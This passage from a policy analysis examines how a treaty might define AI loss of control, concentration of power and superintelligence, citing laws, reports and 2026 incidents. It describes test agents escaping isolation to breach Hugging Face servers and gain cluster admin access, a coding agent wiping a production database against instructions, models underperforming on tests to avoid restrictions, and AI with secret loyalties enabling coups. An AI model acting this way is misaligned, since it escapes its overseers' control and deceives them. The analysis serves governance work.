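Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, based on a 2011 US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

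Their score for damage of *d* dollars is

100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion, roughly their figure for human extinction, scores 100. Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71.

Drafters should be careful with this scale. It is meant to measure both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. An expensive accident that ends within an hour therefore scores as highly for persistence as an equally expensive one that nobody can stop. None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation, although most real incidents so far probably are. The middle degree runs from a $1.4 billion loss almost to extinction, which is too wide a range for a single treaty duty. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact and that better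 measures than economic damage may exist.

### A system acts outside its authorisation

An event definition requires comparing what a system did with what somebody had allowed it to do. The broadest example comes from the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. Stix and colleagues quote its seven alternatives, which include a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" and one that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". The last is a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

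The natural reading is that only the last alternative requires harm to humanity. But a state accused under a treaty with the same list could argue that the word "otherwise" means the first six require it too. Under the natural reading, a shop's chatbot that offers a discount against its instructions is out of control, whereas under the state's reading hardly any system has been so far.

This kind of definition also depends on clear records of what a system was allowed to do. If an operator tells an agent to solve a problem and sets no limits, very little of what the agent does is clearly unauthorised. An operator who wrote strict limits is then easier to accuse than a careless one. A treaty could avoid this by requiring operators to write down a system's permissions before they start it.

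*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Under this definition, loss of control occurs only when a system "diverges from authorised constraints" so far that its operator can no longer prevent unintended outcomes or return it to "a previous safe state".

California added harm instead. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

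- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their modification or removal, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

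An analysis by the California State Assembly gives the same wording. The law does not define "loss of control", so the developer has to work out what the phrase means and then whether anyone was hurt. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that amendments to the bill added the injury condition. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

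If a model copied itself to a hundred data centres and hurt nobody, its developer would not have to report this as loss of control. The developer might have to report it as deception, but only if the model had deceived the developer and the event showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

The developer is the first to judge whether an incident counts, because the report must explain why the incident qualifies. The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, although they will rarely have the evidence.

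New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law in many respects (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). As in California, a report must explain why the incident qualifies, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Cooley, a law firm, also lists incident response among the areas where New York made important additions. A drafter should therefore not assume that the two laws are interchangeable.

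Both states follow a wider pattern. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that recent regulation tends to define narrow categories of harm instead of the general term "AI incident". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, is broader because it also includes cases where an AI system nearly caused harm. A definition that covers near misses could include, for example, an escape that hurts nobody, which would not count under a definition that requires injury.

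### A system that could evade control

A system's capabilities give the earliest warning of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven relevant capabilities: acting autonomously, deceiving, inferring what people believe and want, being aware of its own situation, evading oversight, persuading, and making and maintaining copies of itself. Experts disagree on which combination or level of these would be enough for loss of control, and the Report calls it difficult to say at what point safeguards should become mandatory.

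California's law also requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Developers set these thresholds themselves, but the law defines the incidents they have to report. Loss of control is therefore a risk to foresee under the framework requirement and an injury that has already happened under the reporting requirement.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released in September 2025, is closest to this approach. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it grades risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. A regulator can assess all three before anything goes wrong. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern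 about loss of control in the Framework. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says the Framework acknowledges the threat of an AI that evades its creators' control and gathers resources to replicate itself. Drafters could use the grading to decide which systems need more supervision, but they would need separate wording to define when control is lost, because a high-risk system may still be well controlled.

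Capability evidence also has weaknesses. The Report describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would trigger restrictions. Crossing a treaty threshold would also trigger restrictions, so the tests might be least trustworthy where the treaty relied on them. Testing one copy of a model at a time can also miss what several can do together. In the July 2026 incident discussed below, agents that were supposed to work separately shared their findings. OpenAI judged that this took them well beyond what any single agent might have achieved.

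### People who cannot direct or stop it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) defines loss of control as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model," as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The Code then lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals. It says only that the risks "may emerge from" these sources, so a loss with another cause would still count.

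The word "or" makes the Code's definition broad. A model that engineers cannot reliably direct meets it, even if they can switch the model off in a second. Stix and colleagues conclude that the Code arguably covers incidents that already happen, such as a model cheating on a test. They also mention a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions not to change anything. The 2025 Safety Report's definition excludes such cases because regaining control was simple.

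"Reliably" needs a number before anyone can test it. If engineers run *n* independent shutdown drills and all succeed, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that shutdown fails less than once in 1,000 attempts therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive successful drills. This holds only if the model behaves in a drill as it would in an emergency, and the Report finds that models can sometimes tell when people are testing them.

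The Code defines loss of control as a risk, so providers must assess it before anything has failed. It is one of four risks that they must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The provider makes the first assessment and explains its analysis to the EU's AI Office. Reporting deadlines depend on the damage. The law firm BCLP gives examples of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. An escaped agent that broke into a company could therefore be reportable as a security breach, even if nobody called it loss of control.

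*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The definition only requires that a catastrophe be possible, so responders can act before one happens. But two governments assessing the same incident could disagree in good faith about whether oversight was adequate and whether a catastrophe was possible.

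It would be unwise to define loss of control by its cause, because people can blame the same event on different causes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates this with the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after launching on a very cold morning. One can blame the decision to launch in the cold, or accept that decision and blame a rubber seal that failed at low temperature. Likewise, when an AI agent escapes its test environment, one engineer may blame the agent's goals and another the environment's weak security. If a treaty covered only losses of control "caused by misalignment" (a system's pursuit of something other than what people intended), an accused state would blame weak security instead.

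### Sudden loss and gradual handover

Most of these definitions concern a system that escapes human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that they no longer control those functions in practice. The Report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind.

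Loss of control can be gradual, as when a system evades control bit by bit over a year, or sudden, as when an army hands its targeting decisions to software in an afternoon. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to happen gradually more often than instantly, and uses graded warning levels. At the highest level, control mechanisms are compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

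Evidence of gradual handover is still limited and mostly concerns individuals. The Report cites a study in which, after three months of using AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Neither finding shows that a society is losing control, and the Report calls such wider effects highly speculative.

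A country's hospitals could let software decide which patients to treat first. Every hospital could switch the software off, but after ten years nobody on the staff would have made those decisions without it. Under the EU Code, the hospitals would formally still be able to shut the model down, but a lawyer could argue that the staff can't "reliably direct" something they no longer understand. California's law would fit this case poorly because it requires a catastrophic risk to involve a single incident and every incident report to include a date. Stix and colleagues left this kind of disempowerment out of their scale because it is so uncertain.

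No single operator would notice the change, and nobody could date it to a particular day. Somebody would have to compare, over years, how well people decide with and without the system. The Report mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI. A treaty could require states to hold these drills regularly, but an incident report would not suit a change this gradual. Since the two dangers differ in who judges them, what evidence is needed and how long they take to assess, a drafter who wants to cover both should probably use two terms.

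### Three incidents from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities with fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet from a test environment that was meant to isolate them. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

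The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI says that no human directed any of this and that its customers' data was not affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached other outside organisations. Five months before the breach, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described the relevant abilities as rudimentary and observed in specific laboratory settings.

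In June 2026, an AI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In other tests, which were misconfigured, Anthropic's models breached three organisations. The table rests on three assumptions about both cases: people ended the access once they noticed it, the systems' owners had not agreed to it, and nobody was injured. A state relying on either case would have to prove the facts its chosen definition depends on.

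| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2026 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | The loss was temporary |
| Apollo's scale | Deviation, unless damage passed $1.4 billion | Same | Same | Size of the damage |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, natural reading | Included | Included, if the agent exceeded its intended scope | Included | Scope that people intended |
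| California's SB 53 | Excluded as loss of control; arguable as deception | Excluded as loss of control | Excluded as loss of control | No death or injury |
| EU Code | Included as a risk that materialised | Probably included | Arguable | Whether people could reliably direct the model |
| RAND | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | "Potentially catastrophic" |

New York's law would not apply to any of the three cases, because it was not yet in force. The Chinese Framework would give each system a risk level. A capability threshold would not determine whether the cases count as loss of control either, because a model's test scores are the same whether or not it breaks in anywhere.

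The word "temporary" leaves open when a loss of control begins. Eight days passed between the intrusion into Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. If the loss begins when a system acts outside human direction, it lasted at least eight days. If it begins when people try to stop the system and fail, there may have been no loss, because OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time but didn't know it needed to. Regaining control of the agents also did not undo everything, since some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data had ended up in a public dataset. OpenAI had to lock away one model's weights and delay training runs, which was surely expensive but far from "extremely costly" in a definition written with human extinction in mind.

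"Authorised" is hardest to apply to Anthropic's tests. Suppose a company tells a model to break into a practice target, but a configuration mistake puts a real organisation in its place. The model followed its instructions, so if the operator's permission is enough, the breach was a human mistake and the model stayed under control. The breach was unauthorised if permission has to come from the owner of the breached system.

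A government whose hospital or health portal had been breached would prefer a definition based on whether the owner of the breached system had given permission. But ordinary hackers also act without the owner's permission, so the definition would have to add that no human chose the real target. It would then cover both the Hugging Face breach and the misconfigured tests, but exclude a criminal who directs an AI system to attack a bank.

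Whether the three cases count as loss of control depends most on the definition of "harm". None counts if harm means death or injury. If it includes access to private data, the Hugging Face breach counts, and so do the other two if the agents reached such data. If it includes near misses, all three probably count. California's condition spares the state's emergency office trivial reports, but it also excludes the incident that OpenAI itself called a "warning shot".

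### Ordinary security failures and late warnings

Critics of broad definitions fear that a treaty would turn routine failures into diplomatic events. Companies suffer security breaches every day, and governments do not hold international meetings about most of them. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that loss of control covers a "very wide spectrum", and the paper notes that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically qualifies. Stix and colleagues warn of "crying wolf", because officials who keep hearing of losses of control that turn out to be minor may stop taking the danger seriously. A rival government could also use minor incidents to embarrass a country that reports honestly.

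The Hugging Face breach gives this objection some support. Better isolation and a quicker response to early signs, both standard security measures, might have prevented it. But OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The agents kept working on tasks that seemed impossible and took larger risks as they did. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Fixing the security holes would not change this behaviour, so the next agents might find other holes. That is a good reason to treat the case differently from a breach by human hackers, who can be arrested.

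Narrow definitions have the opposite fault of applying too late. By OpenAI's account, an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. An event definition would have covered the case from that day. California's injury condition was never met, and on any likely reading, the Safety Report's outcome did not occur either. If the agents had been harder to stop, the Safety Report's definition would eventually have applied, but only after responders had found out how hard the agents were to stop.

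An early definition of loss of control helps only if somebody recognises the first sign. An OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Staff could probably apply a short list of signs, such as "the system reached an outside network without permission", more easily than the phrase "loss of control".

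Such a list would also produce many reports of trivial events. That is tolerable if the duty is only to send a short notice to a technical office, but much less so if each report obliges a company to halt its training runs. The case for a broad definition is therefore strongest for sharing information, while emergency measures need a narrower one ([How can one text combine general and precise wording?] gives a model clause).

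## Can a treaty define concentration of power?

Scientists and legislators have at least proposed competing definitions of loss of control. Drafters have much less to work with for concentration of power, partly because people use the phrase for four different situations:

- A few companies hold most of the market for AI.
- One state uses AI to dominate other states.
- A person or group uses AI to seize power inside a state, or to stay in office longer than the law allows.
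- Citizens lose influence over governments and employers because AI does the work that used to require people.

Any of these can happen without the others. A president could use AI to cancel an election even if forty companies in the country competed to supply it, and a single company could dominate the market in a country with healthy courts and a strong parliament. If a treaty used the phrase "concentration of power" without defining it, each accused party could choose a meaning that didn't apply to it.

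### What existing texts cover

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, lists "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development" as a priority. Read literally, this means avoiding only the kind of concentration that drives industrial recovery, which cannot have been the intention. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same words, so the phrase is not just one website's copying mistake. The statement does not specify which markets it means, how to measure concentration or what level is too high. One of the signatories' projects, a platform for public interest AI, might help smaller developers get data and computing power, but nobody is required to monitor market shares.

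The texts treat dominance between states mostly as a problem of unequal access. At the same summit, the UN Secretary-General warned that a "growing concentration of AI capabilities risks deepening geopolitical divides", according to the United Nations. He was referring to both companies and countries, and wanted AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The September Call contains a similar warning. But none of the texts compared earlier addresses the possibility that a state could share medical software generously with its neighbours while using AI to make their armies useless.

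The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to covering a seizure of power inside a state, because its parties must try to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions. But its exclusions for defence and national security weaken this protection too, since somebody planning a coup would probably want to automate the army and security services first.

The text with the widest coverage, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), comes from outside government. It has 33 principles, six of them under the heading "Avoiding Concentration of Power". The declaration's website lists trade unions, religious groups and AI safety campaigners among the endorsers. One principle is against AI monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". Because of the "and", a company could argue that its monopoly does only one of the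 three. Another principle requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work, society and civic life, rather than "unilateral corporate or government decree". That would cover some seizures of power, though "democratic support" could mean anything from a referendum to a favourable opinion poll.

The preamble also describes a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decision-making roles, which would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The reasoning is that workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money and soldiers can refuse orders, so a ruler has to take some account of what these people want, but would have less reason to if they could be replaced. No modern government has yet been able to do without most of its workers and soldiers, so this remains a forecast. The signatories also agree only with the "spirit" of the principles,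 so the exact wording matters less than it would in a treaty.

### How AI could help somebody take over a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that coups have always needed many people. A general needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out, and any of them can refuse or warn the other side. If AI could do these people's jobs, a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

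They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve their official users and pass security tests but act for somebody else once an army depends on them. Such systems might also help build later ones and pass the loyalty on. Or a few officials or executives could keep sole access to superhuman abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, weapons design and persuasion, and use them to gather power until a coup becomes possible.

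This argument is about what AI would make possible if it were considerably more capable and more deeply embedded in armed forces than it has been so far. No coup has yet tested it. That weakness matters less for a treaty, because a rule adopted after the army had been automated would probably come too late.

A treaty could name several parts of this threat model. The wording below is invented.

| Element | Possible wording | Who could observe it | Main difficulty |
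|---|---|---|---|
| AI forces that obey one leader | "Military and police AI shall not carry out orders against parliament, courts or election authorities." | Officers, auditors, courts | The leader may declare an emergency or change the law |
| Secret loyalties | "No AI system in public service shall secretly serve anyone else." | Auditors with access to the model and its training records | A well-hidden loyalty may pass an audit |
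| Exclusive access | "Parliament's overseers shall have access to any AI system the executive uses for security." | Overseers and the developer's staff | Governments keep their best military tools secret |
| The coup itself | "Parties shall not recognise a government that took power by means of AI." | Everybody | The new government already controls the state |

The wording in the first row can't simply ban obedience to one person, because many constitutions already put a single commander-in-chief at the top of the armed forces. AI would remove the people below the commander who can refuse an unlawful order, so the wording has to replace their refusal with another check.

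Exclusive access is harder to regulate because sharing a dangerous model with more people gives thieves more chances to steal it. Giving a small group of overseers access is a compromise, but it works only if the overseers don't owe their jobs to the people they oversee.

### What competition law can measure

Competition law has a ready-made number for concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, square each company's market share in per cent and add up the results. For four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent,

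40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 points.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and this one is well above that. If the two smallest companies merged, the score would rise to 3,400.

The index would appeal to treaty drafters because two governments with the same sales figures would get the same number. But they would first have to agree on the market. Suppose the four companies sell AI models, and a government argues that they compete in the market for business software, which is twice as large. Their shares fall to 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. If fifty small companies with 1 per cent each make up the rest, the index falls to 800, even though the four companies have not changed.

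The bigger problem is that sales don't measure political power. A defence ministry that builds its own model and doesn't sell it has a market share of zero. A company with 10 per cent of the market might run an army's command software, while the company with 40 per cent makes photo-editing tools. Inserting a secret loyalty into a model would not change the index. Low market concentration doesn't guarantee that power is dispersed either, because one government may be able to give orders to every company on its territory.

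The index would be more useful to a treaty body if it measured concentration among the suppliers of a government's critical AI systems instead of the whole market. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy such systems from several independent providers, because that would make it harder for any one of them to take over. An army that bought 90 per cent of its AI from one company and 10 per cent from another would score 8,200. But ten equal suppliers would score only 1,000 even if they all built their products on the same company's model and so shared any loyalty hidden in it. The score could serve as a warning sign, but it would be a poor definition of a breach.

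Competition authorities consider more than the number. In the United States and the European Union, a company may lawfully grow very large by selling a better product, but authorities act against mergers that threaten competition and companies that abuse a dominant position. A treaty on political power could likewise focus on what people do to gain or keep it.

### The African Union's list of cases

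African states have already tried this. Article 23 of the African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, a binding treaty that took effect in 2012, lists five "illegal means of accessing or maintaining power":

- a coup against a democratically elected government;
- an intervention by mercenaries to replace such a government;
- the replacement of such a government by armed dissidents or rebels;
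- an incumbent government's refusal to hand over power after losing a free, fair and regular election;
- an amendment of the constitution or legal instruments that infringes "the principles of democratic change of government".

The words "inter alia" leave the list open to other cases. If diplomacy fails after an unconstitutional change of government, the Union's Peace and Security Council must suspend the state from Union activities. The people responsible may not stand in the elections held to restore democracy, and a court of the Union may try them.

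*A ruler's shield?* (Odinkalu, 2025) recounts how a committee of the Union's predecessor proposed a longer list, which also included governments that refuse to call elections at the end of their term, rig elections or manipulate the constitution to prevent a democratic change of government. When heads of state met at Lomé in 2000, they adopted only the first four cases in the list above. The Charter of 2007 added the amendment clause.

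*Presidential Term Limits and the African Union* (Wiebusch and Murray, 2019) reports that an earlier draft of the clause, later changed in negotiations, covered amendments made "contrary to the provisions of the constitution" in order to "prolong the tenure of office for the incumbent government". Uganda, which had abolished its presidential term limits in 2005, entered a reservation, and other states also objected. The final clause does not mention tenure or incumbents.

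The draft was clearer but in one respect weaker. It would not have covered a president who extended his rule through a lawful amendment, while the final wording can. But the Charter does not define "the principles of democratic change of government", so somebody has to decide what they are.

### Coups against presidents who stay

Wiebusch and Murray list ten military coups between 2003 and 2015 to which the African Union responded with sanctions. By 2019, the Union had never invoked the amendment clause. It came closest in 2016, when its election observers reminded Djibouti of the clause, six years after the country removed its term limits.

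By one count, African states loosened or removed presidential term limits 24 times between 2000 and 2018, and introduced or tightened them 23 times. A rule that treated every change to term limits as suspect would therefore have caught many reforms that strengthened democracy.

Niger and Burkina Faso each experienced both kinds of event within a short time. In Niger in 2009, a referendum removed presidential term limits. The Union's Peace and Security Council endorsed sanctions by the West African regional organisation ECOWAS, but imposed none of its own. The Council suspended Niger after soldiers took power in February 2010. In Burkina Faso in 2014, President Blaise Compaoré tried to remove term limits, and the Union did not consider using Article 23. It threatened suspension and sanctions only after an uprising had driven him out and the military had intervened.

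Neither case is a clean test, because the Charter was not yet in force in 2009 and Compaoré's amendment never passed. But the Charter allows the Council to act when a situation "may affect" a state's democratic institutions, so the Union could have taken up the Burkina Faso bill before any vote.

Enforcement against soldiers has been uneven as well. Odinkalu points out that the Union did not sanction Chad in April 2021, when the military bypassed the constitution after the president was killed, on the grounds that foreign mercenaries were attacking the country. It suspended Burkina Faso after a coup in January 2022, although that country had long been fighting foreign jihadists. In Egypt, the leader of the 2013 takeover stood for president in 2014 and won, although the Charter prohibits such candidacies.

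Vague wording may explain the leniency towards incumbents, or presidents might have protected one another whatever the wording. The fourth case in Article 23 helps to decide between these explanations, because it also concerns incumbents but is much more precise. Odinkalu credits African institutions with establishing that a government can't stay in office after losing an election, citing Ivory Coast in 2010 and The Gambia in 2016–17. Regional bodies were therefore willing to confront a sitting president when the breach was clear.

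This is weak evidence for precise wording, because when a president loses an election, other governments can support the winner, whereas when a president amends the constitution, there is usually nobody else for them to recognise. Politics also produced the vague wording, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of the politics.

AI-assisted entrenchment would probably happen through gradual legislation rather than a coup. A parliament might vote to automate the police, then to give the president emergency command of the system, then to postpone an election on security grounds. Each step could be lawful and have a sensible reason. A treaty clause that covered only sudden and illegal seizures of power would miss all three.

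### Governments write the rule that could accuse them

The main obstacle to a definition is that it could be used against the governments negotiating it. In a treaty on stolen weapons, by contrast, most negotiators can assume that the offender will be somebody else. Uganda's reservation is one example. Another is a 2015 proposal to require every ECOWAS member to adopt presidential term limits. The rule would have been about as precise as a political rule can be, but the heads of state could not agree on it.

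In Odinkalu's view, the rule against unconstitutional changes of government originally belonged to a bargain in which leaders would hold credible elections and leave office on time, and in return nobody would overthrow them. He complains that African governments have kept only the part that protects them, so the rule now protects what another scholar, Omorogbe, calls "a club of incumbents". An AI treaty could have the same flaw, and a dictator could willingly sign it, if it banned the use of AI against a government but not a government's use of AI to stay in power.

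Governments can also object that how a country chooses its rulers is its own business. The charter of the African Union's predecessor prohibited interference in the internal affairs of states, and for about three decades African governments treated coups as an internal matter. The UN Charter also protects domestic affairs ([Can a state invoke a vague term when the danger comes?] explains how).

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights upheld a blockade that Burundi's neighbours imposed after a military coup, on the ground that the coup threatened peace in the whole region. A takeover with AI could also threaten regional peace, especially if the new ruler controlled advanced military systems. A simpler justification for outside scrutiny of a state's internal affairs is that states can consent to it, as they do in every human rights treaty. Consent would not prevent powerful states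 from using the clause selectively against their rivals. The African Union limits that danger somewhat by making suspension its standard response, and it must maintain diplomatic contact with the suspended state.

Another way to address incumbents' self-interest is to let someone else, such as an international court, judge whether a government has breached a treaty. In 2021, the East African Court of Justice ruled that Burundi's constitutional court had violated the East African Community's treaty by allowing President Pierre Nkurunziza a third term. But the ruling came six years after the constitutional court's decision and more than a year after Nkurunziza's death, when the East African court considered the remedies moot.

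Peer review is milder, and governments find it easier to accept. In 2016, reviewers from an African scheme in which states assess one another's governance recommended that Chad restore its presidential term limits. Chad did so in 2018, but the incumbent was still in office when he was killed in 2021.

Negotiators may also be less sure of their own future than the objection assumes. Where parties alternate in power, today's ministers can expect to be in opposition within a few years, and may then be glad of a rule against entrenchment. This argument does little to persuade a president who plans to stay in office indefinitely.

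### Rules about secret loyalties

Secret loyalties in AI systems may be the most promising subject for a definition because governments have selfish reasons to forbid them. A president has as much to fear as anyone from an army whose software secretly serves the company that built it. A provision could read: "No Party shall build, supply or use an AI system that secretly serves anyone other than its official users."

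This wording defines conduct, so a complaining state would have to prove something about a particular system, using training records, test results or testimony from an engineer who worked on it. It wouldn't have to prove that another country is undemocratic or that anybody has too much power. The breach would occur when somebody built the system, perhaps years before a coup. Whether inspectors could find a hidden loyalty is a separate problem, discussed in [Can compliance with a general term be verified?].

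Some examples show how far the clause reaches:

- A defence minister has the army's planning software trained to favour him in any dispute with parliament, and hides this from the army. The clause covers it.
- A state exports software for managing foreign ports that secretly gives its own navy priority. The clause covers this too, so importing countries have a reason to want it even if they care little about coups.
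- A shopping assistant quietly recommends its maker's products. The clause covers this as well, which is surely too broad for a treaty about political power. Drafters could limit it to systems used by armed forces, police, courts, election authorities and essential infrastructure.
- A president openly orders the army to install systems that obey him alone. The clause does not apply, because nothing is secret.

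Intelligence agencies would object to the port example because secretly modifying a rival's software is part of their work. They would want an exception for espionage, but a broad one would defeat much of the rule's purpose. They might accept a ban limited to systems that could command force or decide an election.

A related principle in the Future of Life Institute's declaration, "AI Loyalty", requires AI systems that work in professions such as medicine, finance and law to fulfil the same duties as humans in those professions, including disclosing conflicts of interest. A treaty could extend this principle to public office. Soldiers and judges in many countries already swear an oath to the constitution. The treaty could similarly require developers of military AI systems to declare in writing whose orders each system follows and whose interests it serves. Inspectors could then document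 a false declaration as a breach.

The last example in the list needs its own provision, which incumbents will like much less. A treaty could require two institutions that cannot dismiss each other's members to approve any order for AI systems to act against parliament, the courts or the election authority. Because this rule concerns how a state organises command, outsiders could check at least part of it by reading the law and the procurement contracts. Without such a provision, the ban on secret loyalties would repeat the African Union's imbalance by protecting rulers from plotters without restraining the rulers themselves.

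Neither provision would do much about the slow loss of citizens' leverage. When a factory or a tax office replaces its staff with software, there is no conspiracy or broken rule, so a treaty has no conduct to forbid. It could probably do no more than require states to publish figures, such as the number of people in the police and armed forces who could refuse an order, and the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on wages. These figures would be crude, and either could fall for innocent reasons. But they would allow parliaments and other governments to question a decline while there were still plenty of soldiers and taxpayers.

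## Can a treaty define the dangerous technology instead of the danger?

Because loss of control and concentration of power are hard to define, some drafters write rules about the technology that could cause them. A treaty could ban superintelligence, defined narrowly as AI far beyond human abilities, without mentioning loss of control in any of its obligations. It could also limit a proxy, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, which inspectors can calculate before anyone is hurt. Drafters usually do both, since a ban on superintelligence needs some way to tell whether a system would be superintelligent before it is built.

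### What bills and draft treaties call superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which includes definitions, limits and inspections.

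In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted it, so ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is an earlier draft of Sobel's bill. The definition in the introduced bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

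When Sanders and Casar announced their bill in the United States on 3 September 2026, they gave one definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives a narrower one. All these texts followed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, a short public appeal with tens of thousands of signatures.

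| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | It significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | How many exceptions does "essentially" allow? |
| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | It thinks well enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | How could anyone test this safely? |
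| Sanders–Casar, 3 September 2026 | It matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so; or it could disempower humanity | Which humans, and how broad a range? |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September 2026 | It exceeds humans across most domains; or it could destroy or disempower humanity | Who lists the domains and counts them? |
| Sobel's bill and ControlAI's draft | It can seriously damage UK security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | How much evasion is enough? |

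Chatbots already match most people at translating, summarising and school mathematics, so a prosecutor could have argued that the first version of the American definition banned products on sale. The second version makes that argument harder. But neither version specifies whether "human" performance means that of a typical adult or a leading specialist, and a typical adult's performance is far easier to match.

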